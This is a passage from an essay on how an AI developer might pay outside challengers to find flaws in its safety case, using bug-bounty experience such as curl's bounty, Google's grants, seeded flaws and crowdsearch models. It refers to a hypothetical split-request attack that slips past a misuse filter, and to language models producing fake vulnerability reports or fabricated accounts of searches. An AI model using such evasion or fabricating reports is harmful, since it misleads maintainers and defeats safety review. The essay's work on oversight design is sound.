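| Screener | Accuracy | Invalid reports caught | Valid reports wrongly rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 82.2% | 28% | 9% |
| DeepSeek | 78.9% | 44% | 15% |
| RoBERTa | 88.1% | 43% | 4% |
| GPT-5 with past reports | 88.5% | 86% | 11% |

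The accuracy figures overstate how well GPT-5 screened reports. Since 86 per cent of the reports were valid, a screener that accepted everything would have been more accurate than GPT-5. About two thirds of the reports that GPT-5 rejected in the main test were valid. Without past reports, it caught only 29 per cent of the invalid reports in the same category. Past reports improved this greatly, but about four in ten of its rejections were still wrong.

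Companies probably also publish valid reports more often than invalid ones, which would skew the sample. Only 14 per cent of these published reports were invalid, half the rate HackerOne gave for all reports when it announced the signal requirement.

Screening software that wrongly rejects 11 per cent of valid objections would have about a one in nine chance of discarding the split-request objection. The risk may be higher, because a deep objection to a safety case is less likely to resemble anything the developer has seen before. If the developer had wrongly dismissed similar objections, the software would learn to dismiss this one too. It would be safer to use the software to decide what staff read first, and have a person confirm each rejection.

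HackerOne has offered a service like this, in which software flags doubtful reports and its analysts decide whether to dismiss them. Russchen, in *Double your signal, double your fun*, reports that the share of useful reports rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in early trials. These are the company's own figures, and Russchen doesn't say how many good reports the analysts dismissed by mistake. Screening can also fail to keep a bounty program going, as curl's maintainers found.

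### Newcomers and patterns

Critics worry that track-record rules shut out newcomers. A biosecurity expert who has never reported a software bug has no signal score, but may be the sort of person a public offer should reach. Zellic, which owned Code4rena, wrote that previously unknown auditors regularly outperformed established ones in its contests. Zellic had a commercial reason to praise its open contests, but in some of them Code4rena also offered bonuses to lesser-known participants who matched or beat the best of its appointed lead researchers.

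Newcomers may be at a disadvantage even after they get in. Zheng and colleagues found 259 pairs of very similar reports with different outcomes. In 60 per cent of the pairs, the hunter with the higher reputation got the better outcome, and in 25 per cent the hunter with the lower reputation did. In the rest, the two hunters had equal reputations. This may be bias, but the comparison is rough, because the same weakness can matter on one site and not on another. In one pair, two hunters reported the same weakness in the websites of different organisations, and the one who got the worse outcome was told that no sensitive action was at risk.

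The worry about newcomers has reasonable answers. HackerOne's three trial reports are enough for someone with one deep objection. Code4rena let researchers who ranked in the top fifty on certain other platforms skip its newcomer limits for three contests. NodeSource's *Understanding Node.js' New Signal Requirement for Security Reports* defends the Node.js rule as "sustainability, not exclusion", because newcomers can still contact the security team directly.

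A smaller group may also be good enough. Laszka and colleagues cite an experiment in which thirty people reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, but a random half of the group would together have found them all about 95 per cent of the time. However, a reputation rule doesn't pick people at random, and could easily exclude everyone with a particular kind of knowledge. Safety cases have no equivalent of a signal score yet, so a developer would have to choose reviewers by their qualifications or past work, and might favour those who had been easy on it before.

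Caps could also hide patterns among small flaws, such as the repeated test requests that came from a script. A bundled report keeps one person's small findings together, but if five challengers each notice a few of the repeated requests, someone still has to compare their reports to find the pattern.

Code4rena, answering participants' questions, said that someone who notices that something is "off" but can't explain why it matters has done only half the job, because a developer could easily overlook the problem. Putting that responsibility on the challenger is fair when everyone can read the code. But a challenger to a safety case may see the test requests and not the script that produced them, and then only the developer can explain why the problem matters.

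Some schemes have paid directly for reports on the larger pattern. Code4rena used to reward "Analysis" reports on the whole codebase's design and systemic risks, but it stopped accepting them for contests starting on or after 30 April 2024. Google's *Patch Rewards Program Rules* explain that the programme puts little emphasis on individual bugs because many vulnerabilities come from preventable coding mistakes or missing simple protections. GitLab's *HackerOne Process* includes a separate procedure for vulnerabilities that combine into a chain.

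A developer could similarly refuse to pay for individual minor objections but pay for an argument that several of them have a common cause, with the amount depending on how much that cause affects the safety case. A challenger who noticed the repeats and worked out that the requests followed forty templates would then be paid for objecting to the evidence for subclaim A. To find this pattern, they would need access to the 1,000 requests, not just the filter's score.

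## The case for paying for the search, whatever it finds

Severity weights, caps and deposits apply only to filed objections. If a challenger works for eighty hours and finds no flaw, they file nothing and the developer never learns that anyone looked. People who favour paying for the search think this wastes useful evidence. They would pay a competent challenger for the eighty hours whatever the result, in return for a record of the work.

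The value of a null result depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose the developer of the invented chat model thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its safety case contains a deep flaw, and that a good searcher would find the flaw 60 per cent of the time. If the searcher finds nothing, the chance that the case contains a deep flaw falls to

(0.4 × 0.4) ÷ (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6) = 21%

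The numerator is the chance that a flaw exists and the searcher misses it, and the denominator adds the chance that there is no flaw. If a second independent search also found nothing, the chance of a flaw would fall below 10 per cent. But if a searcher had only a 5 per cent chance of finding an existing flaw, a search that found nothing would lower the chance of a flaw only from 40 to 39 per cent.

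When a bounty turns up no serious flaws, the result is much harder to interpret than when a challenger paid for the search itself finds none. Bounty challengers may have collected fees for the easy flaws and stopped looking, and someone paid only for flaws has no reason to write up an unsuccessful search.

Paying for the search needn't cost more, either. In the earlier example, a deep objection had to earn $64,000 because only one search in four succeeded. A developer that pays $16,000 for every search spends the same on average, and also gets three null results for each deep objection. The challenger's income no longer depends on what each search finds. This assumes that the challenger actually does the work.

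### Google's research grants

Google has offered similar payments since January 2015. Vela Nava (2015) explained in *Security Reward Programs* that bugs in Google's products were getting harder to find, which was good news but could discourage researchers who spent time looking and found little. Google would therefore award grants of up to $3,133.70 before the research began, "with no strings attached". Anyone who then found a bug would still earn the usual reward.

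Google's *Vulnerability Research Grant Rules* list four kinds of grant.

| What the researcher examines | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Newly launched products and features | $500 to $3,133.70 |
| Highly sensitive existing products | $1,337 to $3,133.70 |
| Whether a recent security fix works | $1,337 to $3,133.70 |
| Ways of abusing Google's products | $500 to $3,133.70 |

The grants are for Google's most successful regular bug hunters and for experts it invites. People who have already reported bugs can apply, and a panel gives priority to those who have earned rewards. Finding nothing doesn't affect a researcher's chance of another grant. Google asks recipients to complete an optional survey about what they examined and found, so that it can learn which products have had a lot of outside scrutiny and how hard it is to find flaws in them.

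The rules also explain why Google didn't simply raise its rewards. It wanted to pay for time spent on services where researchers would probably find nothing, because it benefits from knowing where bugs are hard to find. A higher reward per bug wouldn't give it that information.

In late 2025, Google was still inviting applications and calling the programme experimental, after more than ten years. The rules don't include the number of grants Google has awarded or what the recipients found. Wang and colleagues' study of Google's price rise doesn't help, because they excluded bugs connected with grants. The programme's survival suggests that Google considers it worth the money, but that is weak evidence that grants lead to better searches than bounties do.

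The grants are also small. At $200 an hour, the largest pays for less than 16 hours, or about a fifth of the deep search in the example. That may be enough for someone who already knows Google's products and can also hope for a bounty. A developer would have to offer much more to get a biosecurity expert to spend two weeks on an unfamiliar safety case.

The grant for checking recent fixes is probably the easiest to copy. Suppose the developer answers the split-request objection by building a filter that reads whole conversations. The developer has every reason to believe the filter works. A bounty would pay only someone who got past it, but a grant would also pay someone who tried ten variations of the attack and reported that the filter stopped them all.

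### Where the challengers looked

Len (2024) worries in *On The Limitations of Audit Competitions* that audit contests leave some code unexamined. Auditors look for the kinds of serious bug they know best and then move on to the next project, so they may skim or ignore code that seems unlikely to contain one. In August 2024, the five main platforms were running ten contests at once, far more than any leading auditor could examine properly. Four recent contests averaged 5,342 lines of code and lasted two or three weeks.

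Len presents this as a possibility and doesn't measure how much code went unread. He also has a commercial interest in the argument, since his company, Runtime Verification, sells audits, and he recommends hiring an audit firm before and after the contest and spending no more than half of the initial security budget on contest prizes. But the worry is reasonable, and a list of accepted findings can't resolve it, because the list doesn't show where people looked and found nothing. A fixed fee doesn't resolve it either unless the auditor says what they examined.

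The same thing could happen to the invented safety case. The 1,000 test requests contain plenty of small errors, so challengers might all work on the filter and ignore the drill with the twenty employees. A coverage record would show this, because it lists which parts of the argument a challenger examined, how and for how long, and which parts they left out.

In one entry, the challenger might report spending 30 hours on split requests, writing the 30 questions in four different ways and giving the answers to a biologist, who thought none of them would help a beginner. In the next, the challenger might report not checking whether an attacker could use several accounts. The developer could then hire someone else to check that. A report with only the words "no serious concerns" wouldn't help the developer decide what to examine next.

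A detailed record is also harder to fake. The developer can check its own logs to see whether anyone asked the model the thirty questions, and can ask a second biologist to read the answers. But thinking about the argument leaves no logs, and a language model could easily write a plausible account of several days spent doing it.

### Paying people to check scientific papers

University of Bern's *ERROR* describes a programme that pays for both the search for errors in scientific papers and the result. Scientific papers have more in common with safety cases than software does, because reviewers have to ask whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The programme has 250,000 Swiss francs of funding from February 2024 to January 2028. Its staff choose important papers, starting with psychology, find people to check the data, code and study materials, and decide how serious each error is.

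Slashdot's *Pay researchers to spot errors in published papers* quotes the terms from an article by the psychologist Malte Elson, who co-founded the project. Reviewers earn a base rate of up to 1,000 francs per paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs depending on the size of the error. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Cash reward for finding errors in influential articles* reports a minimum of $285 for a reviewer who finds nothing and an extra $2,835 if the work leads to a recommendation to retract the paper. The paper's authors receive 250 francs for their help and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none.

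The project needs null results to estimate how common errors are, which is one of its aims. If reviewers reported only the papers with errors, there would be no record of how many papers they had checked in total. A developer likewise needs to know how many people searched, because two deep objections in a year would be alarming if three people had looked, but less so if forty had.

In July 2025, about seventeen months after the launch, Elson reported only four completed reviews in *The ERROR project*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. One had found a major error that affected a core conclusion. The project plans about 100 reviews, so it will have to work much faster to finish on time. It also needs authors' consent to review their papers, and Elson acknowledges that this will leave many highly cited papers unchecked. Authors who doubt their own work are presumably less likely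 to agree, which would make errors look rarer than they are.

*ERЯOR*, the abstract of a 2026 talk by Elson, Hussey and colleagues, lists estimating the benefits and costs of paid checking among the project's goals. Such an estimate would be useful to a developer, but it wouldn't show whether the base rate improves the search. Every reviewer receives the base rate, so there is no group without it for comparison.

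### Whether fixed pay invites idleness

The main objection to paying for the search is that a challenger can take the money and do very little. Paying per finding avoids this problem. A report of no flaws from a challenger who barely looked is also worse than no report, because the developer may rely on it. In the earlier calculation, the developer would believe that the chance of a deep flaw had fallen to 21 per cent when it was really 39 per cent.

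Google and the Bern project both add a reward for discoveries, but a modest bonus can still leave a challenger financially better off taking the fee and skipping the search. Suppose the developer pays $16,000 for the search and another $16,000 for a deep objection. An honest search has a one in four chance of earning the bonus, so a challenger who skips it gives up $4,000 on average but gains eighty hours, which are worth $16,000 elsewhere. To make the search worthwhile for someone who cares only about money, the bonus would have to be $64,000, the same as the original fee.

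Fixed pay therefore has to rely on the challenger's conscience or reputation, or on some way of checking the work. Google relies partly on reputation, since it chooses people who have already found bugs.

It is unclear how much worse people search when they earn a fixed fee. Bershadskyy and colleagues (2025) looked for a difference in *A laboratory experiment on using different financial-incentivization schemes in software-engineering experimentation*. They recruited participants from a German university's computer science faculty and asked them to review a short program with three deliberately inserted bugs. Participants knew that the program didn't work properly but not how many bugs it contained.

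One group received a fixed €10. Another had a scheme that imitated unpaid open-source development, with a participation fee, a reward for finding all the bugs and a charge for the effort of checking. The third received a fixed payment plus a bonus based on an organisation's performance, because software professionals had chosen this combination most often in a survey. The researchers designed the schemes so that people could expect to earn about €10 under each.

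They scored participants on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed bugs and false alarms:

score = 2 × bugs found ÷ (2 × bugs found + false alarms + bugs missed)

Someone who found two of the three bugs and wrongly marked one correct line would score 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. The scores showed no statistically significant difference between the three schemes, though Bershadskyy's team saw some trends they thought deserved further study. The team had expected no significant difference, because with 20 to 35 people per scheme the experiment could reliably detect only large differences.

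This is only slightly reassuring about fixed pay. The experiment doesn't test pay per finding directly, because no group earned a fee for each bug. Participants also had little reason to be idle, since they sat in a laboratory for about 45 minutes with nothing else to do. A challenger at home could spend most of two weeks on other paid work.

### Testing searchers with seeded flaws

A developer could check whether challengers are really searching by planting known flaws in the safety case. Suppose it plants five. A real searcher finds each one with a chance of 0.6, and an idler who skims the document finds each with a chance of 0.05. If the chances are independent, the probability of missing all five is

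real searcher: 0.4⁵ = 1%

idler: 0.95⁵ = 77%

A challenger who finds none of the seeded flaws has probably not done the work. If the developer had assumed that one challenger in five was an idler, finding none would raise the probability that this challenger was one from 20 to 95 per cent. But 23 per cent of idlers would find at least one seeded flaw by luck. The developer could require challengers to find more, at the risk of failing honest ones.

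| Seeded flaws needed to pass | Real searchers who fail | Idlers who pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 5 | 1% | 23% |
| 2 of 5 | 9% | 2% |
| 3 of 5 | 32% | 0.1% |

The figure of 0.6 may be too high. Before the main experiment, Bershadskyy's team tried out three programs, each with three inserted bugs and three reviewers. On the program the team eventually chose, the reviewers made four of nine possible detections. At that rate, a real searcher would miss all five seeded flaws about 5 per cent of the time. Across the three programs, the reviewers made 11 of 27 possible detections and raised 17 false alarms. But they spent only 8 to 14 minutes on each program, so a longer search might find more.

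A more serious problem is that the seeded flaws may not be independent. If all five are arithmetic errors, a challenger who spends eighty hours thinking about attackers may miss every one. An idler could also give the document to a language model. If the model found each seeded flaw half the time, the idler would miss all five only 3 per cent of the time, and the test would no longer separate idlers from challengers who had searched.

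Seeded flaws can also help the developer judge how much evidence a null result provides. The earlier calculation assumed that a good searcher would find a deep flaw 60 per cent of the time. If a challenger finds three of five seeded flaws, the developer has some evidence for that figure, provided the seeded flaws are as hard to find as a real deep one. Five is a small sample, so the developer would do better to pool results from several challengers.

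### Planting a flaw in a safety argument

Planting a minor flaw in a safety case, such as a wrong total or a missing date, is as easy as planting a bug in software by changing a line of code. But finding that flaw would show only that the challenger had proofread the document.

A convincing deep flaw is harder to write, because the developer has to think of a way its argument could fail and keep the rest of the case consistent with the flawed version. The best source is probably an earlier version of the developer's own case. Suppose its staff had thought of split requests themselves, built the filter that reads whole conversations and added a test of it. They could give challengers the version from before those changes and see who noticed the gap. The document would look natural because it was once the real safety case.

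The developer could also withhold its list of known doubts and count how many each challenger found, without putting anything false in the document. Developers may already have such doubts on record. Google DeepMind, for example, had already noted half of the roughly twenty defeaters that Barrett's team listed. The drawback is that challengers would spend paid hours rediscovering problems the developer already knew about.

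It can also be hard to tell whether a challenger has found a seeded flaw. A planted software bug has a location, but a challenger to a safety case might write that "the tests may not reflect a determined attacker", which could refer to split requests or to almost anything else. The developer should write down in advance what would count as finding the flaw. It also has to keep the altered copy away from anyone deciding on the release.

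When a challenger reports an embarrassing objection, the developer could cheat too, by claiming to have planted it. Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024), in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, suggest several ways for a company to prove which bugs it planted. The simplest for a safety case would be to have a notary keep a sealed list of the planted objections. A cryptographic commitment does the same job without a third party. The developer publishes a digital fingerprint of the list before the search and reveals the list afterwards, and anyone can check that the two match.

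They also discuss zero-knowledge proofs, which could show participants at the start that a planted bug exists without revealing where it is. This works for some software because a computer can verify that the bug is real, but there is usually no such test for a flaw in an argument.

Nobody appears to have published a trial of seeded flaws in a safety case, so it is unclear whether experienced challengers would be fooled.

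### Planted bugs as a way to attract searchers

Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske's main reason for planting bugs is to get more people to search. In their model, each person compares the cost of searching, which only they know, with the reward they can expect. Anyone who searches has a fixed chance of finding each bug, and if several people find the same one, a random draw decides who gets the prize. A planted bug has no value to the company, but its prize makes searching more attractive.

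One of their examples has two potential searchers, each with a search cost between 0 and 1. A real bug exists half the time, and when it does, a searcher finds it half the time. Finding it is worth 2 to the company, which has 0.5 to spend on prizes.

| | Whole budget on the real bug | Budget shared with a planted bug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prize for the real bug | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Prize for the planted bug | none | 0.21 |
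| Chance that each person searches | 12% | 22% |
| Chance that someone finds the real bug, if it exists | 12% | 21% |
| Company's average net gain | 0.088 | 0.111 |

The planted bug works so well because everyone who searches finds it, which makes the reward more certain. Gersbach and colleagues show that, in general, one planted bug is enough and it should be as easy as possible to find. Planting a bug helps most when the company cares a lot about real bugs, when real bugs are likely to exist, or when the prize budget is small. In this example, planting stops helping once the budget reaches about 0.94.

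A prize for a bug that every searcher finds is in effect a fee for taking part, so the result supports paying for the search. But in the model, people either search properly or not at all. A challenger to a safety case could find the easy flaw in ten minutes, collect the prize and leave. To detect this, the developer needs more than one hard flaw, because a challenger who searches properly and has a 0.6 chance of finding a given flaw would still miss it 40 per cent of the time.

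Gersbach and colleagues suggest other uses for planted bugs that fit a safety case better. A company could give priority to reports from people who had also found a planted bug, much as it might use a track record. It could also place planted bugs at different depths to see how many people were searching and how far they had got. They discuss these uses only briefly and don't include them in the model.

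### How a paid searcher affects everyone else

A developer might hire an expert to search and also keep a public bounty open. *Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023), which uses an earlier version of the model, shows that hiring the expert can lower the overall chance of finding the flaw. The expert always searches and might find the flaw, so everyone else has a smaller chance of winning the prize and fewer of them search. The expert's work may or may not make up for the loss of those searchers.

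This example uses their model with invented figures. The safety case has a 40 per cent chance of containing a deep flaw, and each searcher has a 60 per cent chance of finding it if it exists. The prize is $100,000, and the search costs even the best-placed outsiders $16,000. With no paid expert, a lone searcher could expect to win $24,000, so some people search. If the pool of potential searchers is large, the model predicts that about one and a half will search on average and that they will find an existing flaw 58 per cent of the time.

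Now the developer hires an expert who finds the flaw 40 per cent of the time, and announces that nobody gets the prize if the expert finds it. A lone outsider can then expect only $14,400, less than the cost of searching. All the outsiders stay away, and the chance of finding the flaw falls from 58 per cent to 40. A better expert, with a 60 per cent chance, would also drive them away, so the developer would be paying for an improvement of two percentage points over the outsiders alone.

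*Decentralized Attack Search and the Design of Bug Bounty Schemes* (2023) concludes that a company should make sure its experts are good enough compared with the crowd. A summary of an earlier version is more positive and says that paid experts can make a bounty more efficient even though fewer other people take part.

The model has only one flaw to find, so it can't show what happens to minor objections. It also can't show whether fixed pay makes an expert lazy, because it assumes that the expert always searches. But it does suggest that a developer should combine the two kinds of pay carefully. If the developer in the example hired the weaker expert but promised outsiders the full prize even when the expert found the same flaw, the outsiders would have as much reason to search as before. The chance that somebody found the flaw would then rise to 75 per cent. In return, the developer would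 pay the expert's fee and occasionally a prize for a flaw it already knew about.

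## The case for removing the payment

The fourth position is that a developer should accept objections from anyone and pay for none of them. The remedies described so far all still offer money, so the developer needs ways to stop people from collecting it without doing useful work. Someone has to grade severity, hold deposits or check that a paid searcher actually searched.

If the developer removed a flat fee, it would lose little of the work it most wants. In the earlier example, a deep search paid so badly that anyone who attempts one probably has some other motive. Removing the fee therefore takes away the financial reason for filing minor objections and hardly affects the reason for looking for deep ones. The developer would lose much more if it had been offering $64,000 for a deep objection.

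### Curl's bounty, 2019 to 2026

The best-documented example is curl, the data transfer tool that Daniel Stenberg founded and still leads. Its first real bounty began in April 2019 (Stenberg, *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, 2026). The project paid the first rewards, almost $17,000, from donations. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund supported by software companies, paid the later ones, so the main burden on the project was the time its maintainers spent on reports.

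*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a talk in which Stenberg said that the bounty's rewards ranged from $500 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. He thought the top prize was why every report was labelled critical. By the time the bounty closed, it had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, a little over $1,100 each on average, and Stenberg still considered it quite successful.

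The trouble was the falling share of reports that turned out to be real vulnerabilities.

| Period | Share confirmed |
| --- | --- |
| Two years to spring 2022 | 13% (17 of 129) |
| Start of the bounty to about the end of 2023 | 15% (64 of 415) |
| 2024, before the decline | about 15–16% |
| January to early July 2025 | about 5% |
| 2025 as a whole | below 5% |
| Spring 2026, without a bounty | about 15–16% |

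The number of reports to curl also rose, from about two a week in the first half of 2025 to three or four a week later in the year, by Stenberg's count. According to his *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), about a fifth of the reports in the first half of the year were "AI slop", his term for language model output that the sender hadn't checked. Other reports were just as bad but not obviously AI-written.

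Stenberg also wondered whether the bounty's first five years had used up the easy flaws, which would lower the confirmed share even if nobody's behaviour had changed. But people found so many more vulnerabilities in 2026 that this can't be the main explanation, unless the new tools had made more flaws easy to find.

### Cheap to write, expensive to check

Long before language models, bounties attracted people hoping for quick money. Some searched curl's code for suspicious patterns and reported whatever came up. Stenberg didn't mind them much, because he could dismiss their reports almost as easily as crude spam.

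A report from December 2023 was harder to dismiss. It described a serious memory error in good English and proposed a fix, and its sender had a decent reputation on HackerOne. Stenberg read the relevant code three times in nineteen minutes without finding the error. He questioned the sender until the afternoon, then concluded that the error didn't exist. In May 2025, by his own account, he wasted far too much time on a report that included a demonstration and the output of a debugging tool. The supposedly faulty function wasn't in curl, and the output was fake.

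Before language models, the sender of a convincing report usually had to understand the code, reproduce the problem and explain its effects. Bugcrowd's *sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation* argues that a model can now make it look as if the sender did all this, using only a few tokens, while checking the report takes as much work as before.

In the earlier example, careless objections paid $100 an hour, half as much as minor ones. If a language model cut the time to file a careless objection from 15 minutes to one minute without changing the chance of acceptance, careless objections would pay $1,500 an hour, more than minor ones. Even if only one in 150 were accepted, they would still match the $200 an hour from minor objections. An hour of careless filing would produce 60 objections, which the developer's staff would need 30 hours to reject.

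The burden on curl was even greater. Its security team had seven members, and each report occupied three or four of them for half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. When one report in twenty was real, the team spent between 30 and 240 hours for every vulnerability it learned about, not counting the repair. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl, so one false report could take up all of that time.

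### What curl tried first

Stenberg added a question to the submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI. People answered honestly for three or four reports, then stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. HackerOne also lowered a reporter's reputation when curl rejected a report, but this did little to deter people who had no reputation to lose.

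Stenberg also tried public ridicule, and thought it helped somewhat. But in his weekly email of 16 January 2026, he described a long discussion with someone who accused him of ruining their professional life. He thought this was an exaggeration, since he knew only the person's alias, but it reminded him that the senders were often ordinary people misled by a language model, and that the next one might be a teenager making a single mistake.

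Stenberg also considered charging for submissions, but rejected the idea because international payments and refunds would mean more work, and because a charge would put off some people with real findings. In August 2025, he listed three steps to try in order: leave HackerOne, drop the bounty, then add friction such as a deposit. He already suspected that dropping the bounty wouldn't change much.

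In January 2026, curl received seven reports within sixteen hours. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability, and the year's total had reached twenty by the 16th. The project decided to stop paying bounties at the end of the month. It wrote in its new policy that bounties give people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith", according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. heise online's *curl* reports that Stenberg told one commenter that nothing could stop the slop, but that removing a strong incentive might slow it.

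### After the money stopped

Curl ended its bounty on 31 January 2026. At the same time, it stopped taking reports through HackerOne and asked people to use GitHub instead.

On 4 February, Stenberg posted that ending the bounty might not make much difference. By 12 February he could see that submissions had fallen, but he couldn't tell why, and some slop had already reached the new inbox. On 27 February he wrote that the project had received only eight reports during its month on GitHub and had confirmed one.

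Stenberg's *curl security moves again* (2026) announced a return to HackerOne from 1 March, still without a bounty. GitHub was a poor fit, partly because the maintainers couldn't publish invalid reports there or label them as slop. New reports began to arrive as soon as the old inbox reopened, as if people had been waiting for it, so much of February's lull may have come from the move to GitHub. The reporters didn't seem to expect money either, as none had questioned the lack of a reward by 13 March.

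Quality then improved sharply. In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reported that slop was no longer a problem and that the share of reports confirmed had returned to its 2024 level or slightly above. Almost every report now involved AI. But reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, and by late May curl was getting more than one a day, four to five times as many as in 2024 (*The pressure*, Stenberg, 2026).

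The number of reports doubled and the confirmed share tripled, so there were roughly six times as many real vulnerabilities in 2026 as in 2025. Reports that weren't vulnerabilities also increased, from about 95 in every 100 reports in 2025 to about 170 in the corresponding 200 in 2026.

The curl maintainers could hardly do anything else. They stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July, except from paying support customers, and Stenberg called it possibly their best decision in a long while. He knew of no harm from the pause but said it was too early to be sure. The first release after the pause fixed nine vulnerabilities, and the next, in October, fixed twenty-two.

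From 26 October, curl required people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that outsiders could help assess and fix them. Only reports of suspected high or critical flaws stayed private. More than 90 per cent of submissions in recent years had quickly turned out to be below high severity. Stenberg expected the change to spread the work among more people, but not to reduce the work per report.

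A developer could do the same with minor objections to a safety case. Outsiders could easily help confirm that twelve test requests were repeats. The split-request objection would have to stay private until the developer had fixed the problem, because it describes a working attack.

### More real bugs, few serious ones

In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that looks for security flaws in open-source software, sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email to curl's maintainers, who had signed up to receive such reports. The table compares the maintainers' verdicts with the earlier record. Its second row is approximate because it combines figures that Stenberg gave at different points in 2026.

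| Reports | Vulnerability | Ordinary bug | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of the bounty to about the end of 2023 | 15% | 19% | 66% |
| 2026, without a bounty | about 15% | about 43% | about 42% |
| OSS Scanner's 45 reports | 11% | 80% | 9% |

An ordinary bug reported as a vulnerability is much like a minor objection, because the reporter is right that something is wrong but has overstated its importance. If the 2024 mix was similar to the first row, curl was receiving around ten times as many of these reports in 2026 as in 2024, although it wasn't paying for them. Many involved combinations of settings that no real user would choose.

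All five vulnerabilities confirmed from the November batch were low severity. Stenberg wrote that the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial. The project had already begun to raise its standard for calling a bug a vulnerability. It couldn't dismiss every low-severity flaw, because the public catalogue of vulnerabilities has an appeals process and someone else could add the entry. Safety cases have no such outside body, so a developer would find it easier to dismiss both minor and deep objections.

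A serious flaw did turn up without a bounty. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used the same scanner to report a bug that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The curl project rated it high severity, the first bug to get that rating since October 2023, and brought its next release forward by two weeks. Stenberg strongly praised the report and the accompanying demonstration.

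### What the missing money explains

When asked on social media why the reports had improved, Stenberg (posting as bagder) replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". In a quick poll he ran in April, which he called unscientific, people from more than twenty other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, reported the same trend. These projects are unlikely to have all just ended a bounty.

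In 2025, while curl still paid bounties and slop was wearing its team down, the project also received good AI-assisted reports. In October, Stenberg reported that the maintainers had reviewed 809 possible problems from two AI tools, ZeroPath and Aisle, and had confirmed and fixed about 15 per cent, or about 120. In December, all three vulnerabilities awaiting publication had come from AI-powered tools.

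Paying bounties doesn't seem to have been enough to cause the flood. According to figures HackerOne gave Stenberg, reports to other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, stayed mostly flat or fell slightly over four quarters in which curl's rose sharply. Bounties weren't necessary either. At Stenberg's talk in February, an audience member said their project had never had a bounty but had seen a 600 per cent increase in such reports.

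Money could still have made things worse at curl, as Stenberg suspected. The project is famous, its code is public, and its top prize was large enough to tempt people who knew nothing about the project. Some of the February fall may have come from ending payments, but the data can't separate that effect from the effect of moving to GitHub. Because the better tools had also changed the reports within weeks, nobody knows how much slop curl would have received in March with the bounty still running.

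The little effort needed to write a report also helps to explain why people kept sending them to curl after payments ended. Credit alone will persuade few people to spend a week writing a report, but if it takes only a minute, even a small chance of being named on a published vulnerability may be enough. Stenberg had noted years earlier that finding a flaw in curl brought a researcher prestige, and he thought many senders of slop sincerely believed they were helping.

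Removing the payment has a clearer effect on the budget. In April, Stenberg expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026. Paying the old average of about $1,150 for each would have cost about $57,500, more than half of what the bounty had paid out in almost seven years.

### Programmes that paused, and some that didn't

The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid for curl's rewards, stopped accepting submissions on 27 March 2026. It had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Four fifths of its rewards went to finding flaws and one fifth to fixing them. HackerOne, which hosts the programme, said AI-assisted research was speeding up discovery and had changed the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them. This differs from curl's complaint in January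 because it applies even to accurate reports, which are a problem if nobody has time to act on them.

The pause also ended the bounty at Node.js, which had relied on the fund since 2016. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* makes clear that the project didn't choose this, so it shouldn't count as another case of maintainers concluding that bounties do more harm than good.

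The case of Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, is closer to curl's. It suspended payments because it received so many illegitimate AI-generated reports, as heise online's *Due to AI* describes. Nextcloud still credits people for valid reports, but they must verify each one by hand and prove it with screenshots.

Bugcrowd kept paying but introduced stricter rules in March, after its queue grew by 334 per cent in three weeks, almost entirely because of poor submissions. Ten invalid reports in a row now lead to a 30-day suspension and an identity check, and anyone who submits reports in bulk to farm rewards can be permanently banned. The identity check addresses the weakness that made curl's bans ineffective. However, Bugcrowd sells bounty services, and it gives no figures for the queue since then.

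Some large companies, including OpenAI and Google, have raised their top rewards instead, but they have paid staff to read what arrives.

### Unpaid work on a company's safety case

Curl's maintainers lacked people as much as good reports. In May, Stenberg was spending nearly all his days on security reports and wanted more companies to fund the project so that it could pay more developers. A well-funded AI developer can hire enough people to review objections. It also has a motive for closing a bounty that curl lacked, because every deep objection threatens the release of its own product. If such a company said it was too overloaded to hear objections, the claim would deserve some suspicion.

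Stenberg accepted in 2025 that ending payments might drive away some highly skilled researchers. When the bounty closed, he hoped the best ones would still report what they found. It's unclear whether they did, because he hasn't published a comparison of who reported before and after. etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties* reports that one skilled researcher, Joshua Rogers, who is known for finding bugs with AI, thought closing the bounty was a great idea.

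Curl paid nothing for the high-severity flaw of September 2026, but the person who found it worked for a large AI company and used that company's tool, which weakens the case as evidence for unpaid work. Similar help for a safety case might come from a rival developer, a university or a government institute. A rival would have the right skills, but it would also have a commercial interest in delaying the release, and the developer might refuse to show the rival the confidential parts of the argument.

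Volunteers would have less reason to examine a safety case than to examine curl. Anyone can download curl's code and run a model on it, and a confirmed flaw earns the finder permanent public credit. A safety case may be partly secret, and a volunteer would be working for free for a company that could easily pay. The review of Google DeepMind's scheming case took about four person-months. At 160 hours a month and $200 an hour, a volunteer review of that size would be $128,000 of unpaid work.

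Some people would still challenge a safety case without payment because they fear what the model might do. The developer could make this easier by publishing as much of the case as it safely can, answering objections in public and crediting those who raised them. But volunteers choose which risks to examine and when, so the developer couldn't count on anyone having looked at the monitor before the release date.

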